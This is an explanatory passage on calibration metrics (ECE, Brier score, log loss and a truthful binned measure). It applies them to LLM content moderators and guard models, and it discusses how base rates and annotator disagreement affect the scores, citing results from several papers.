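This noise also helps explain why Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins can reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues reproduced the reversal with many versions of image classifiers. Versions with a lower log loss had a lower top-class ECE with 2,000 bins but a higher one with 20.

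### A truthful alternative

For yes/no detectors, an earlier paper by Hartline, Hu and Wu proposed the first calibration measure that is exactly truthful on a fixed sample. It uses equal-mass bins and squares the total error in each:

T = (1/n²) Σ_b (Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ))²,

where the inner sum covers the items in bin b. With B bins, T is the usual binned squared error divided by B.

The proof is short. Let qᵢ be the true probability for item i. The outcomes are independent, so the expected square of a bin's total error is

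(Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ))² + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

The second term is noise. Its sum over all bins counts each item once, so the total does not depend on the forecasts or the number of bins. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero for honest forecasts. Absolute gaps do not split into these two terms, so ordinary ECE rewards forecasts that reduce the noise.

Lu and colleagues extend the measure to several classes by computing T for each class against the rest and averaging, and they prove that the average is truthful. Applying T to the top class alone is not truthful, because a uniform guess can have a lower expected T than the true probabilities. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and each item belongs to one known class with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. For the top class, the true probabilities have an expected T of 0.09/n. A uniform guess has only 0.0099/n,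 because its top class is right just 1% of the time, which produces little noise. When T is averaged over all the classes, the true probabilities have the lower value, 0.0018/n compared with 0.0099/n for the uniform guess.

Among calibrated detectors, the expected value of the new measure is proportional to the expected Brier score. Lu and colleagues use this to prove that if one calibrated detector is at least as good as another under every proper scoring rule, it also scores at least as well on the new measure, for any number of bins. But as the sample grows, the new measure approaches zero for a calibrated detector, while the Brier score generally does not.

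The proof does not cover miscalibrated detectors, and for the thousand items the ranking changes with the number of bins. With the observed frequencies taken as the true ones, tied items in random order and T multiplied by 1,000 for readability, the expected value for the constant forecast is 0.21 for any number of bins. For the original detector, it is 0.71 with 10 bins, 0.22 with 100 and 0.19 with 200, so the detector scores worse than the constant forecast with 10 or 100 bins and better with 200. Lu and colleagues expect a stable ranking only when the miscalibration is about as small as the sampling error, and this detector's gaps of 0.05 to 0.10 are larger than that.

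They tested the measure on six networks trained on CIFAR-100, saving versions throughout training and applying temperature scaling to each. The new measure generally ranked the versions in the same order as log loss, whether they used few bins or many. To compare different networks, however, they used the longest series of versions on which log loss, the Brier score and two other losses all agreed. That comparison provides little evidence about cases where those losses disagree, which is when a user most needs guidance.

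### Reporting both, matched to the loss

Another view is that a calibration error and a proper score should be reported together. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* supports this by comparing standard methods with the useless recalibration method mentioned earlier, which replaces every top-class probability with the network's accuracy. The comparison uses a vision transformer and 40,000 ImageNet images. The Brier scores are summed over the classes.

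| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 0.045 | 0.241 | infinite |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 0.051 | 0.272 | infinite |
| Accuracy as confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The useless method has by far the lowest ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it would look like the best method to anyone who saw only those two figures. The Brier score and log loss both show that it is useless. The paper names several influential studies that report little besides accuracy and ECE in their main text, though it does not dispute their findings.

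The calibration error should match the loss. The squared L2 error is the calibration term of the Brier score, while the usual L1 version of ECE is not the calibration term of any proper scoring rule, so the paper recommends reporting the L2 error with the Brier score. Subtracting the square of the L2 error from the Brier score then gives the refinement error.

Subtracting the squared calibration error from the Brier score does not give the exact refinement error for multi-class detectors, because researchers can rarely estimate the calibration error of the whole probability vector. The paper suggests pairing a Brier score over all classes with a top-class calibration error. The squared top-class error is only a lower bound on the squared calibration error of the whole vector, so the remainder after subtraction includes both refinement error and any miscalibration that the top-class error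 misses.

Reporting both the Brier score and expected calibration error prevents the worst misreadings, but it does not determine which detector to choose when the two measures rank detectors differently. The paper also does not resolve whether the Brier score or log loss suits a given use.

### A test on content moderation

Content moderation shows how far these measures are from settling a practical choice. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave language models about 1,400 texts from seven safety benchmarks and asked whether to flag each one as unsafe. About half the texts were harmful. The probability of "flag" came from the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers. Hu ranked five models:

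| Model | ECE | Log loss | Accuracy | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 0.73 | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 1.51 | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 2.44 | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 1.26 | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 1.42 | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

OLMo has the lowest ECE and the lowest log loss, but it misses more than half of the harmful texts, while Gemma misses 7.5 percent. Reporting a calibration error and a proper score together would not have revealed this problem to a user, because OLMo ranks best on both.

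All five models also have a worse log loss than a constant forecast of 0.5 for every text, which would have a log loss of 0.69 and an ECE close to zero. The models do so badly because they are often wrong with near certainty, which log loss penalizes heavily.

Hu reports no Brier scores, but the other figures allow a rough estimate for Gemma. If Gemma was overconfident at all levels of confidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.995. Nearly every mistake then adds almost 1 to the sum of squared errors, and the correct answers add almost nothing, so the Brier score must be close to the error rate of 0.17. Gemma would therefore do better than a constant forecast of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25, even though it does far worse than that forecast on log loss.

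Overconfidence is also the easiest of these faults to fix. When Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the texts, the ECE on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No decision changed, because temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5. OLMo's tendency to answer "safe" would need a different correction, such as a lower threshold or Platt scaling, which would catch more harmful texts but also cause more false alarms.

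It is harder to change how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Hu simulated sending the lowest-confidence half of the texts to human reviewers. On the remaining texts, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3 to 8.4 percent, while OLMo's was still 24.7 percent. Recalibration that keeps the order of the confidences cannot change these figures.

Hu also computed the ECE separately for harmful and benign texts, and described Llama as nearly perfectly calibrated on the harmful ones, with an ECE of 0.030. Because this splits the texts by their true label, the results mainly show that Llama flags almost everything.

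### Guard models

Guard models are language models trained to detect unsafe prompts and responses. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), using ECE as the main measure of calibration. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 14.4 percentage points, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4. Most of the guard models tended to be overconfident.

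A guard's ECE can vary widely between data sets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4 points on one set of prompts and 33.8 on another, and the first Llama-Guard ranged from 9.0 to 68.1. The highest figure comes from HarmBench, whose prompts are all harmful. ECE on such data mainly reflects how often a guard confidently calls a harmful prompt safe, and it cannot reflect false alarms.

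Even the direction of the calibration error can change. On prompts designed to get around safety measures, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 points and an F1 score of 92.8 percent. That F1 score means at most 13 percent of its decisions can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13 of the 34.9 points, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

Hu compared four guards with the general-purpose models on the same texts, leaving out one benchmark about everyday morality. On data outside their known training data, the guards averaged an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. All four also raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 percent of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 percent, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

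### When harmful content is rare

Half of Hu's texts are harmful, but on most platforms the share is far smaller, which changes the probability of harm at a given score. Suppose a detector is calibrated on balanced data and gives 100 texts a score of 0.9, so 90 are harmful and 10 are benign. If only 1 percent of all texts were harmful, harmful texts would be one-fiftieth as common and benign ones 1.98 times as common. Texts scoring 0.9 would then include 1.8 harmful ones for every 19.8 benign ones, so their probability of harm would be 1.8/21.6, or about 0.08.

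This assumes that harmful and benign texts each keep the same spread of scores. If they do, a score from balanced data can be corrected through its odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. The correction multiplies the odds by π/(1 − π), where π is the new share of harmful texts. At the new base rate of 1 percent, the odds for a score of 0.9 fall from 9 to 9/99, which again gives a probability of 0.08. A score on balanced data would have to be 0.999 to correspond to a 90 percent chance of harm at the new base rate. Temperature scaling on balanced data cannot make this correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and at the new base rate that score should be 0.01.

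The base rate also affects which model is best. Hu finds that OLMo makes the fewest mistakes, counting both kinds equally, when at most 5 percent of texts are harmful. But that comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. The table shows the weighted number of mistakes per 1,000 texts, 10 of them harmful, with each false alarm counted as one.

| A miss is as bad as | Flag nothing | OLMo | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma |
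|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 100 | 151 | 176 | 277 |
| 30 false alarms | 300 | 259 | 228 | 292 |
| 100 false alarms | 1,000 | 638 | 410 | 344 |

OLMo is not the best option in any row, and this holds for every base rate and however heavily a miss is weighted against a false alarm. For each percentage point of benign texts that it flags, OLMo catches 4.7 percent of the harmful ones, while Qwen catches 4.9 percent. So whenever OLMo's flags are worth their false alarms, Qwen's are worth more. The difference is small and could be sampling noise, and another threshold could improve OLMo's results. Still, although OLMo has the best ECE and log loss, it offers no clear advantage under any weighting, at least with the threshold that Hu used.

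### When annotators disagree

Both ECE and the Brier score compare a forecast with a recorded label. When people disagree about the right answer, the label is usually the majority vote, so an accurate forecast of human opinion can look badly calibrated.

When people disagree about the right label, ECE can give a worse score to a model that exactly reproduces their votes than to an ordinary model. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows this on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of sentences has votes from 100 people. An oracle that outputs the exact share of votes for each answer always agrees with the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But its average confidence is only about 0.75, so its ECE is 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling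 lowered to 0.03.

The Brier score also depends on which label is used, because its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of that label. If 70 percent of annotators would call a text harmful, the majority label is "harmful". Against that label, a forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 and a forecast of 1 has an error of 0. Against the label of a randomly chosen annotator, the expected squared error is 0.21 for the forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for the forecast of 1.

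Recalibrating on majority votes can therefore move a model's probabilities away from human opinion. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) constructed data with two clear groups and an ambiguous one, in which 70 percent of annotators choose one class and 30 percent another. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which made the network more confident. The ECE fell from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points against majority labels, but rose from 6.3 to 9.6 against the labels of randomly chosen annotators.

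One remedy that needs no extra annotations is to fit the temperature to a single randomly chosen annotator's label for each item. Tao and colleagues found that this worked as well as using the full distribution of votes on all four of their data sets, although two of them used simulated annotators.

In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) proposes changing the measure instead of the labels. SMECE replaces the share of positives in each bin with the average of labels that are themselves probabilities, such as the share of annotators who said yes. In his simulation, a model that outputs the true probabilities has an SMECE of zero. When he rounds the labels to yes or no, the model's ordinary ECE is 0.115 with either 500 or 10,000 items. He also argues that ECE favours overconfident forecasts in general, but his argument considers one item at a time and fails for bins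 with many items whose outcomes are random draws from the true probabilities. SMECE also shares a weakness with ECE, since a constant forecast of the average label gets a perfect score.

Baan and colleagues avoid that weakness by comparing the forecast with the votes item by item. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast probabilities and the vote shares. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by more than three quarters but lowered its average on this measure only from 0.26 to 0.22. The measure needs many votes per item, because with a single vote it becomes the absolute error, which rewards overconfidence.

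Majority labels are still the right target when the majority decides the outcome. If a platform removes whatever most of its reviewers consider harmful, a forecast of 0.7 is too low for a text that the majority will certainly reject. The same forecast is correct for a user who wants to know how likely one reader is to object, if 70% of readers would.

Safety-Flag uses the labels of its source benchmarks, which define harm in different ways. In ToxiGen, one of these benchmarks, people rated toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu excludes the statements rated 3. The calibration figures for ToxiGen therefore leave out the borderline statements, which annotators probably dispute most.
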